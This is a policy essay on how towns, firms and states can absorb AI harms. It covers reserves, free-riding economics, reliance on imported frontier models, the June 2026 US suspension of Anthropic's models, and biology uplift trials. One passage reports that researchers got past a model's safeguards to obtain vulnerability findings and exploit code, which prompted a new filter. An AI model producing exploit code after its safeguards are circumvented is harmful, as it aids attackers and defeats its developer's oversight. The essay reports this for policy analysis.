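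The council still has to check whether its measures work, for example by sending staff fake requests and counting how many they approve. It also has to watch for new methods. If the criminals start telephoning with a clone of the contractor's voice, labels on emails no longer help, but the second approval and the emergency fund still do. The council then goes through the three steps again.

Whole societies can be much slower than this. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. They recommend that developers release frontier systems in stages to give everyone else more time, but a town council cannot require this.

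### Reserves, incident response and shared defences

Larger actors need more than an emergency fund. In *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the National Resilience Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, calls for larger reserves of medicines, food and farm supplies, and for regular stress tests across several sectors. Redundancy can also mean being able to switch off one part of a system. Jackson recommends that data centre operators develop ways to isolate one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off every other customer.

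Incident response means deciding in advance who will notice a problem, who may act on it and whom they must tell. The British government is working on this for AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government expects that a major incident involving agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies it has planned for. It will also look at how organisations could report near misses, from which people can learn the same lessons as from accidents, with much less harm.

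Some defensive technology, such as the software repair that the small foundation might fund, can protect people far from whoever paid for it. In two British pilots, frontier AI helped officials find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Other countries that use the same software can install the repairs too, whereas a stockpile of antibiotics helps only the people doctors can reach with it.

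Attackers can find flaws with the same tools, so it matters who gets them first. Bernardi and colleagues suggest giving defenders access to frontier systems while criminals still have only weaker ones. By the October estimate mentioned earlier, open-weight models trail frontier systems in hacking by six to seven months, so defenders have roughly that long to make repairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology, and that AI may increase it. A country should therefore be more careful about sharing AI tools for biological defence than about sharing a software patch.

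Firms may spend too little on resilience because the spending doesn't fully protect them. A company can secure its own systems and still lose business when an AI agent at its supplier fails. Jackson notes that researchers described this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when firms had reason to doubt that spending on security would help if connected firms spent nothing. The proposed answer was collaboration between businesses, though Jackson adds that regional or national governments could also take the lead.

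### Measures that help against many harms

Some ways to absorb harm are useful whichever harm occurs. A cash reserve can pay for repairs after an attack, extra nurses in an epidemic, or support for people who lose their jobs. A vaccine against one virus is useless for repairs or job losses, but may be far more valuable than cash in an epidemic.

The choice between specialised and general measures depends on how confident an actor is about which harm will occur. Suppose a country expects one of four harms, any of which would cost it 400. A specialised measure would cut the cost of one of these harms by 40%, saving 160. A general measure at the same price would cut the cost of any of them by 15%, saving 60. If the four harms are equally likely, the specialised measure saves only 40 on average, so the general one is better. The specialised measure is better if the country thinks the harm it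 targets is more than 37.5% likely, because 37.5% of 160 is 60. Even then, a country that can't bear the worst case might prefer the general measure, since it saves something whichever harm occurs.

Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* calls this approach "threat-agnostic" and recommends it to philanthropists, partly because few of them fund it. The organisation gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the American government could detect and respond to AI threats. Our small foundation could afford a grant like that. Founders Pledge also argues that resilience is easier to achieve than prevention because it can build on existing crisis management. That is plausible for disaster plans and reserves, but less so for mechanisms to shut down dangerous AI systems, which it also lists, because these need the cooperation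 of whoever runs the computers.

General measures are also weaker when several emergencies happen together, because a country can use a reserve only once. The Lords committee's full report, *Are we ready?*, found that British plans deal with a power cut, a cyberattack or a biochemical hazard, but not with several emergencies at once or with one that sets off another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. A hospital that relies on a generator, extra nurses and deliveries should check whether other hospitals in the region expect to use the same ones.

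### How well the measures work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that many measures to build resilience to AI are in early development or lack systematic evaluation. It sorts them by what they do before, during and after a shock, and its examples include these.

| | Cyberattack | Biological or chemical attack | Fake content and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist the shock | A second login step; regular searches for vulnerabilities | Screening of DNA orders and customers | Media literacy; labels on AI-generated content |
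| Keep critical functions running | Isolating infected systems while backups take over | Early detection, contact tracing and quarantine | Detecting and labelling fakes in real time |
| Recover | Restoring systems from offline copies | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Correcting false content and notifying people |
| Adapt for next time | Incentives for better security; incident reports | Stronger international biosecurity rules | Legal liability for spreading undisclosed fakes |

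These examples all come from harms that didn't involve AI. Research on disasters, health and climate suggests that such measures can make societies less vulnerable and help them recover, but the report finds little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI harms. Public education, for instance, might help with many AI harms, but its value depends on the harm and on the community's language, income and circumstances. For job losses, the report suggests monitoring which occupations are at risk, then providing unemployment insurance, retraining and lifelong learning.

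Recovery measures are a safer choice than detection because older experience with them probably carries over better to AI. A hospital can restore records from an offline copy in the same way whether a person or an AI agent damaged the originals, while software that detects fake videos has to keep up with every improvement in the software that makes them. However, AI may increase the number of attacks, and a hospital that recovers well from one break-in a year might not manage one a month.

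There is little dedicated funding for resilience to AI. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million for projects to protect societal systems, in grants of up to £200,000 each. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience to AI, but that sum also covers other work. The report gives a familiar reason for underinvestment, which is that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single investor receives much of them.

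*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes resilience as necessary when prevention is difficult, and notes gaps in putting incident response into practice. Because evidence is lacking, actors have good reason to begin with cheap measures they can test themselves. The town council can learn within a month whether its staff follow the rule about bank details, whereas a national AI education campaign could run for years without anyone knowing whether it had prevented any fraud.

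### Measuring resilience

Gandhi and colleagues propose a Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to identify a country's weaknesses under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm worse, such as heavy reliance on online services or a shortage of hospital beds. Coping capacity is what a country can use immediately after a shock, including emergency services, medical stockpiles and cybersecurity staff. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more specialists or screening DNA orders. Assessors choose indicators for each heading and fill them in from statistics, questionnaires or expert opinion.

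A trial on Australia found that 30.5% of surveyed businesses with at least ten employees had experienced a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of 19.5%. An international index placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The 15% figure is probably more useful to a minister than the index ranking, because it shows what the government's own offices do.

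Other indicators were much weaker. Lacking better data, Gandhi and colleagues used the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to represent the supply of cybersecurity professionals. They couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they hadn't defined a target or collected the same data for other countries. They also left out loss of control because they thought its definitions were too undeveloped.

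In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. They compared 21 of Microsoft's public documents with 16 indicators. The documents covered resilience best where it fitted the company's products, such as security tools, and less well where a promise could cost money, such as compensating people harmed by an agent or disclosing incidents. Public documents can't show what Microsoft does privately, but they suggest what a customer should ask for in a contract.

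Nobody has tested whether companies that score well on these indicators have fewer or milder incidents. Simons and colleagues also warn that "resilience" can become a buzzword, and discuss the objection that it passes responsibility to people who had no say in building the technology. The hospital's backups are still worth having, even though the hospital is paying to protect itself from risks that other people created.

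### States without the institutions

Most resilience plans depend on institutions that low-income states may not have. Bernardi and colleagues list technical, financial and institutional capacity as a condition for adaptation. A country with few electrical engineers would take longer to restart its grid after an attack. Quarantine needs working clinics, reliable food deliveries and a public that trusts official advice, and a government can't create these in a year, even with foreign money. If criminals use AI to rob a new digital bank, the country may have nobody who can repair its systems, and customers may go back to cash.

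Even rich countries struggle to build resilience. The Lords committee considers Britain underprepared, although the country has dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected to the others. In a low-income state that copied this arrangement, meetings would take up the time of the few trained officials.

One reply is that such a state can copy the defences without copying the institutions. A software patch, a second login step and a rule about changing bank details cost little to reproduce. Small states can also learn from one another. Estonia, with about 1.3 million people, suffered a national-scale cyberattack in 2007. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Estonian public bodies, banks and the technology company Nortal argue that most nations are now "the smaller force", because they face more attacks than they can handle.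 Estonia's experience is valuable, but it already had a capable administration, and Nortal has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells digital services.

A state can also buy protection, if someone will sell it. When Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release, it gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and over 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Most governments did not receive access. Even when a tool is available, the state needs staff to install it and act on its warnings. If a foreign company does this work, local people may never learn how, and the company can later raise its price.

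Low-income states should judge a defence by what it takes to run as well as by its price. An AI system that scans the power grid for intruders needs engineers every day, while a rule that two people must approve a large payment needs only a short explanation. Some of these states may also have fallbacks that richer countries have given up. If shops still take cash and nurses still keep paper records, the cheapest step may be to keep both working as the country goes digital.

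## Relying on stronger allies or building independent defences

A low-income state that can't test its own software is safer when engineers in a richer country repair the programs both countries use. The poorer state is then free-riding, meaning it benefits from protection that others pay for without contributing to it. This can be sensible for a state with a small budget, because it leaves money for other things. In other cases free-riding leaves everyone exposed. Whether it does depends mostly on how separate efforts combine.

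### Three ways efforts combine

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways that contributions to a public good can combine. In the total-effort case, contributions add up, as when villagers pile sandbags on one wall. In the weakest-link case, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams search for a cure and one success is enough for all.

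Suppose a large country and a small one can each buy protection at $5 million per unit. These are invented values for each unit, in millions of dollars.

| | First unit | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the large country | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Worth to the small country | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |

On its own, the small country would buy one unit. If the two countries' efforts add up, the large country buys three and the small country buys none, because a fourth costs $5 million and is worth only $2 million to it. If the small country bought one anyway, the large country would buy two instead of three, so the small country would spend $5 million without making anyone safer. With free-riding, neither country will buy the fourth unit alone, although it is worth $6 million to the two together.

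If both countries are only as safe as the less protected one, each must buy a unit before either benefits. The small country stops at one, so the large country has no reason to buy a second. But the large country can pay $0.5 million towards the small country's second unit. It then gains $3.5 million, which is its $9 million benefit minus $5 million for its own second unit and the $0.5 million contribution.

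If only the best shot counts, the large country buys three units, and anything the small country buys is a duplicate.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian analysed who contributes to a shared good. When the good depends on everyone's combined effort, the party that gains most relative to its costs does all the work. The same usually happens with best-shot goods, which depend on the largest single effort. With weakest-link goods, which depend on the smallest, the party that gains least relative to its costs determines how much everyone contributes.

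Hirshleifer found that people come closest to buying enough protection in the weakest-link case and fall furthest short in the best-shot case, with the total-effort case in between. If all the countries are alike, a country that spends too little on a weakest-link good lowers its own protection, so it gains nothing by free-riding. With a best-shot good, one country pays for everyone's protection but considers only its own benefit when deciding whether to pay. Suppose a software repair costs $50 million and would save each of 200 countries $1 million. The total savings would be four times the cost, but no country would gain by paying for the repair alone.

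### When free-riding is safe

A repair to a widely used program is a best-shot good, because once one competent team has written it, a second team's repair adds nothing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about 50 organisations used its Mythos Preview model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own code. When one of these organisations ships a repaired program, customers who install the update benefit even if their country has never had access to Mythos.

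A shared network is closer to a weakest-link good. Suppose the regional hospital shares a records network with 19 clinics, and each of the 20 organisations has a 5% chance per year of letting an intruder in. The chance that at least one does is 64%. Halving the hospital's own risk reduces that chance only to 63%, but halving the risk at all 20 reduces it to 40%. The hospital might therefore do more good by paying for a second login step at the clinics than by buying itself another intrusion detector. DNA screening works in a similar way when an attacker knows which suppliers don't check their orders.

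Diplomatic pressure is closer to total effort, since twenty governments that object to a model's release exert more pressure than two, even if the pressure doesn't rise in proportion to their number.

Most recovery capacity protects only whoever pays for it, so having a generous ally is rarely a reason to go without it. One hospital's offline backup, for example, does not protect another hospital.

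Free-riding is sensible for a small actor when someone with more at stake will do the work anyway and share the result. A middle power of eight million people, for example, can leave Microsoft to fix flaws in Windows. Free-riding is dangerous in a shared network, where one poorly secured clinic can let an intruder into all the others, and in diplomacy if every country decides that its voice is too small to matter. A free-rider can also be left exposed if the provider stops sharing.

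### The case for importing frontier AI

Most countries can't build their own frontier models. Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives* that the most ambitious projects outside the United States and China promise to match the computing capacity America had a year ago, while American companies keep building. He also doubts that a new technique would let a smaller country avoid competing on computing capacity, because finding and using it would probably both take a lot of computing power.

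Leicht argues that countries nevertheless need the best models, because criminals and hostile states will get models close to the frontier by stealing them, bypassing their safeguards or downloading open-weight ones. A government with much weaker tools may also struggle to process a flood of AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings.

Leicht warns that a national AI company can make things worse if the government mistakes it for a way to reach the frontier. Officials who have spent a few hundred million dollars on it will be tempted to wait another year before admitting that it has failed. They may also make ministries and firms use its products. He jokes that French civil servants start meetings by trying an approved video tool for five minutes, then switch to a phone call because it doesn't work.

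Leicht and Ball argue that adapting imported AI suits middle powers because they already have working economies and bureaucracies that it can improve. On this view, a country should spend the money it saves by not building a model on the hospitals, tax offices and cyber agencies that will use one.

The need for the best model varies greatly by task. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that a model close to the best is good enough for most uses in manufacturing, healthcare and shipping. That seems right for drafting appointment letters but is less convincing for finding software flaws, where a defender with a weaker model may miss what an attacker finds.

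### The "Vassal's Wager"

Conjecture and ControlAI call relying on a superpower the "Vassal's Wager". It pays off only if the superpower wins the AI race without a devastating war, keeps control of its own AI, and then respects the smaller country's sovereignty. If each of these has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the smaller country's chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

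The odds of fair treatment may also get worse with time. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that if the best AI also improves AI fastest, the leader's advantage can only grow. A country that waits to negotiate would then have less and less to offer.

This argument about superintelligence is serious, but independent defences would not solve the problem it raises. A national data centre and a stock of spare parts would not protect a country against a state with overwhelming military power or an AI that nobody controls. Anyone who thinks the wager is bad has more reason to work on prevention than to build a weaker national model.

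Independent defences help more with ordinary unreliability. Leicht describes three levels of risk for a country that imports AI: the supplier can raise its prices or quietly provide a worse product, cut the supply when computing power is scarce, or cut the country off completely. He considered a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility. In June 2026 the United States cut off every foreign user of two models for just under three weeks.

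### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic had been widening access to Mythos that spring. At the start of June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Canada, Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. It also offered access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, after weeks of talks.

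Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two versions of a newer model that the company released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It had about 90 minutes to do so, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. Stanciuc's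 *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) notes that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company beyond the order's reach.

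Allied governments objected to the US curbs on access to Anthropic's models and asked for exceptions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). At the G7 summit in France the following week, Britain requested an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). France's President Macron said his country wouldn't buy models that someone could switch off overnight. On the same day, he led talks on getting Anthropic's models to Europe through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

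Access came back in stages, and some users never lost it.

| User | Access after 12 June |
|---|---|
| Users of Anthropic's older public models | No interruption |
| Cisco and Dragos, two American companies | Kept Mythos Preview |
| A selected group of American organisations | Mythos 5 again, after US approval on 26 June |
| The general public, worldwide | Fable 5 again from 1 July |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 by September, without the newer version 5.1 |

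The approval of 26 June covered "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* says one American worry was that Mythos had reached partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

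The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in Amazon's report, but Lutnick reserved the right to impose a licence requirement again. Australia's security agencies had received the Mythos preview only about two weeks before the ban. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic’s Fable AI but not Mythos* reports that Australians got Fable back at the start of July while the agencies were still waiting for Mythos.

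ENISA waited longer, which Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes partly to months of wrangling over access terms. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, reportedly didn't receive version 5.1.

### What nineteen days can and cannot show

The suspension is good evidence that the supplier's goodwill is not enough. Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers and called the order a misunderstanding, but it still cut off their access the same evening. A better contract would not have helped. A local data centre running Anthropic's software would not have helped either, because the order restricted access by people's nationality, not by where the computers were.

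Allies weren't exempt either. A government that relies on the best American model for its defence should expect to get it later than American organisations do. ENISA's three-month delay was about half the lead that frontier models had over open-weight ones in hacking in October, so it lost much of the advantage of having a frontier model. American firms had a head start even before the ban. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* puts this head start at two months as of late May and predicts similar delays for future models.

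The episode is much weaker evidence of how badly a long cut-off would hurt. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few hospitals or ministries could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* reports that France's research minister warned of harm to mathematics and the sciences, but that warning came during the cut-off and isn't a measurement of the damage. Losing a model that had run a country's payment checks for two years could be far worse.

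The episode is also weak evidence about deliberate coercion. The United States acted over a security worry, in practice cut off Americans too, and relented once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. It might behave differently if it wanted a trade concession or a military base. The quick reversal might mean that cutting off customers does too much damage for Washington to keep it up for long, but officials might equally have relented because they had got what they wanted.

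One suspension also isn't enough to estimate how often others will occur. Axios reports that the research firm Gartner warned this one probably wouldn't be the last. That same month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners approved by the US government, so the pressure didn't come only from Anthropic's dispute with the administration.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country should rely on stronger allies also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) bases its advice on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading models are than open-weight and other cheap ones. Combining these two variables gives four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. What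 a country should do with additional effort differs in each scenario.

In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and a few American companies have a large lead, with systems that nobody can easily copy and that US security agencies push to restrict. Imported AI is the best defence, but also the one an ally is most likely to withhold. A country that makes something the AI industry can't do without should use that to bargain for access, and perhaps for safety rules too. A country without such leverage should put more into defences that work without frontier AI, such as offline backups and staff who can run services by hand. Prevention is most technically feasible in this scenario because so few developers have the dangerous capabilities, but most outsiders would need a coalition to influence them.

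If the gap is large but progress is slower, countries have time to negotiate. An agreement on who gets which model, and how soon, might stay useful for years, so diplomacy is a better use of staff time than it would be if countries had to renegotiate after every new model. Until the agreement exists, hospitals need fallbacks for the services they have already handed to imported AI.

If AI advances quickly and any country can download a model almost as good as the best, being cut off from the best models matters little. Attackers can download these models too, so limits on the leading companies would do less to prevent misuse. The money should go to installing defences quickly and recovering when they fail. Slow approval of security tools would also do more harm in this situation.

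If progress is slow and the gap is small, AI is more like ordinary software. Countries can buy from whoever is cheapest, keep a second supplier and spend most of their effort on using AI well and safely. Building a national frontier model makes the least sense in this case because having one brings so little benefit.

The world at the end of 2026 has features of more than one scenario. Progress is fast, and the best open-weight model was about three months behind on general tests, which favours local models for much office work. The gap in hacking was about twice as large in October, and governments restrict the strongest security models. A middle power could sensibly plan for different scenarios in its tax office and its cyber agency.

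### Chokepoints as a guarantee of access

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think finding leverage in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, because Washington will hesitate to cut off a country that could cut off something in return. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply important parts of the chip industry, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out, and American export controls on AI would be hard to sustain without them.

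Dutch and Japanese users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else in June, despite their countries' leverage as suppliers to chipmakers. Perhaps the suspension was too short for their governments to use that leverage, or perhaps a threat to cut off chipmakers over one AI model wouldn't have been credible. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain framework, while their access was still restricted, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). That suggests they weren't making their cooperation conditional on access to models.

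Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that allies help the United States compete with China in return for guaranteed access to American AI models. It concedes that the guarantee would be hard to enforce, since it isn't clear what Britain could realistically do if the United States took the help and withheld the models anyway.

Seeking leverage may also deepen dependence. Leicht has come to think that Europe's industrial data and expertise could give it a strong position alongside American labs. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls this "a recipe for further capture". The objection is stronger for production data than for services such as maintaining chipmaking machines, which a company can stop providing at any time. A factory can't take back data it has handed over, so it may have nothing left to bargain with the next year.

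The middle power of eight million people has no such company, so for now it can't rely on controlling a chokepoint. It can bargain jointly with neighbours that do control one, or pay for some independence.

### What partial independence costs

Independent robustness means protection that still works if allies, suppliers or foreign AI companies withdraw. Almost no one can achieve full independence in AI. Leicht estimated that an allied frontier developer would cost $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. If countries with a combined 500 million people split this by population, the middle power would pay 1.6%, or $2 billion a year. Cheaper forms of independence protect against some kinds of supplier failure.

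The cheapest option is to be able to switch suppliers. This is Leicht's answer to rising prices, and it mostly requires software that can work with more than one company's model. It also helped in June, when the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos. But the US government could cut off two American suppliers at once. Suppose each company has a 4% chance per year of failing a customer for its own reasons, and each government has a 3% chance per year of ordering its companies to stop. A customer with one supplier then has about a 7% chance per year of losing access. With two American suppliers, the chance of losing both is about 3%, nearly all of it from a US government order. With suppliers in two countries whose governments act independently, it falls to about 0.5%.

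To guard against a shortage of computing power, Leicht recommends buying from data centres in several countries, because nobody can stockpile AI services the way they stockpile oil. A country can also build its own data centres, though this costs more. Neither measure would have got around an order like the one in June.

An open-weight model on a local computer would have kept running. The sixteen H100 chips priced earlier at $500,000 are about enough to run a very large open model for a small agency. If the chips last four years and the agency pays three engineers $100,000 each, the total with electricity comes to roughly $450,000 a year. Nobody can recall the model, but its developer could stop publishing new versions, and the old one would then fall behind. Leicht told Axios that open Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes and carry relatively little risk. A cyber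 agency should still test one for hidden flaws before connecting it to anything important.

Countries can also share the cost of a larger fallback. Leicht suggests that European allies could keep a company like France's Mistral as a joint reserve in case they lose American models. Techzine reports that the EU plans to have a secure platform for testing advanced models ready by the end of 2026, although being able to test a model doesn't mean being able to run one in an emergency. But a shared data centre may be too small when many members need it at once. If ten countries pay for one that can serve three at a time, it can support a single member under attack but not all ten when criminals attack the whole region.

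Whether a fallback is worth its price depends on how often the ally will fail to deliver when needed. Suppose imported AI saves the middle power $50 million a year in damage from cyberattacks. A fallback that keeps 20% of that protection would save $10 million over a full year without the import. If the fallback costs $0.5 million a year, it pays for itself when the import is unavailable more than 5% of the time.

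| Fallback | Yearly cost to the middle power | Protection it keeps | Worth buying if the import is missing more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model for the cyber agency | $0.5 million | 20% | 5% of the time |
| Share of a regional data centre | $2 million | 60% | 7% of the time |
| Share of an allied frontier developer | $2 billion | 100% | Never, for this purpose |

These inputs are invented, except for the estimates for chips and the frontier developer. A frontier developer would also bring in revenue and do much besides cyber defence, so the last row isn't enough to decide whether allies should build one. It does show that fear of a repeat of June's events is a poor reason to spend $2 billion a year on one.

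Nineteen days is about 5% of a year, and ENISA's three months is about 25%. A cautious government should therefore consider the two cheaper fallbacks, although one bad year isn't a forecast. How often the import is missing during an attack also matters, and that rate may be higher than on an average day. If criminals attack American and foreign networks at the same time, American companies may need the computing power themselves, and the US government may be least willing to share its best tools.

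The low-income state may be unable to afford even $500,000 a year, and it may find three capable engineers harder to recruit than the money is to raise. Its neighbours would benefit from helping if their banks and hospitals share networks with its own, just as the large country gained by paying for part of the small one's second unit. They could install a shared open-weight model at a regional centre and let the poorer state's officials use it for free.

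## Which AI harms can be absorbed and which cannot

Most AI harms lie somewhere between those that can be reversed, such as a hospital losing records it can restore, and those that can't, such as the death of a country's entire population. An actor's judgement about where each harm lies in this range affects its budget more than any other judgement does.

### Four tests

Four questions help to sort AI harms:

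- How much warning do people get?
- Does the damage spread faster than they can respond?
- Can they reverse it?
- Does the cause keep working against recovery?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain why warning and speed matter. A disease with a long incubation period can spread widely before anyone recognises the danger, and a crash set off by trading algorithms may be over before a person can act. The cause of a harm can also obstruct recovery without intent, which is why they advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer, but an enemy that adapts to each attempt at recovery is much harder to recover from.

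Reversibility has a standard formula in economics. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, uses it in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026):

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

W is the total value of the future, averaged over the ways it might go. In each future, c_t is consumption at time t, u converts consumption into wellbeing, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts later years. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A recession lowers c_t for a few years, while extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently.

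Suppose a country's wellbeing is worth 100 a year and it discounts the future at 2% a year. A disaster that halves its wellbeing for five years reduces its total discounted wellbeing by about 240, and losing everything forever reduces it by 5,000. Losing 5% forever reduces it by 250, slightly more than the five-year disaster. A slow harm can therefore be as bad as a violent one if nobody can reverse it.

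Most cyberattacks are among the easier harms to absorb. They come quickly and with little warning, but staff can usually restore what was lost once they have shut the intruders out.

### Biological attack

Leigh explains that a natural disease that kills its hosts quickly has less chance to spread. Someone who engineers a virus might avoid that trade-off. No known disease combines the worst levels of spread, deadliness and resistance to treatment, but each occurs in a different disease.

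How well a country could absorb an attack with a new virus depends heavily on how contagious the virus is. Suppose masks, testing and isolation reduce the number of people each patient infects by 70%. If each patient would otherwise infect three people, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. But a measles patient in a population without immunity infects about 12 to 18 people. If each patient with the new virus would otherwise infect 15, the same measures reduce the number to 4.5, and the outbreak keeps growing fast.

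Societies could probably absorb most biological attacks, though with great loss of life, and perhaps not the most extreme ones. They have recovered from epidemics as severe as the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europeans. A virus doesn't plan against its victims, but its makers may have designed it to resist vaccines and could release another.

Terrorists using biological agents have so far lacked the skill to do much damage. Leigh cites a count of 33 such attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. AI could change this by teaching attackers laboratory skills.

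*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that possibility. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless one. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

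The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, which was not a significant difference. More people in the AI group kept cells alive (69%, against 55%), and the group usually got further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

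This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

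AI helps more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. It also reports that AI agents beat the median human expert at evading the screening of DNA orders, so screening may become less effective.

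Models have also improved since the trial. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. These are a developer's judgements about its own models, and they don't measure what novices achieve in a laboratory. But they are a good reason not to assume that the trial's results still hold in late 2026.

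Attacks don't increase in proportion to skill, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and a wish to kill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future trial showed that AI made novices five times as successful.

After an attack, local measures could still save many lives. The middle power of eight million people could monitor its wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. If cases double every three days, detecting the outbreak 12 days earlier means facing one sixteenth as many cases. The country could then use rapid tests to find patients, draw on stocks of protective equipment, and order vaccines based on designs that scientists can quickly adapt to a new virus. The regional hospital could isolate patients and protect its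 nurses. General measures like these are safer than a large stock of one vaccine because, as Leigh notes, an engineered virus may not resemble any natural one.

### Economic loss and dependence

Economic harm from AI comes with years of warning and spreads slowly enough for parliaments to act. It is unclear whether a country can reverse the harm, and whether it will keep losing income to AI while it tries to recover.

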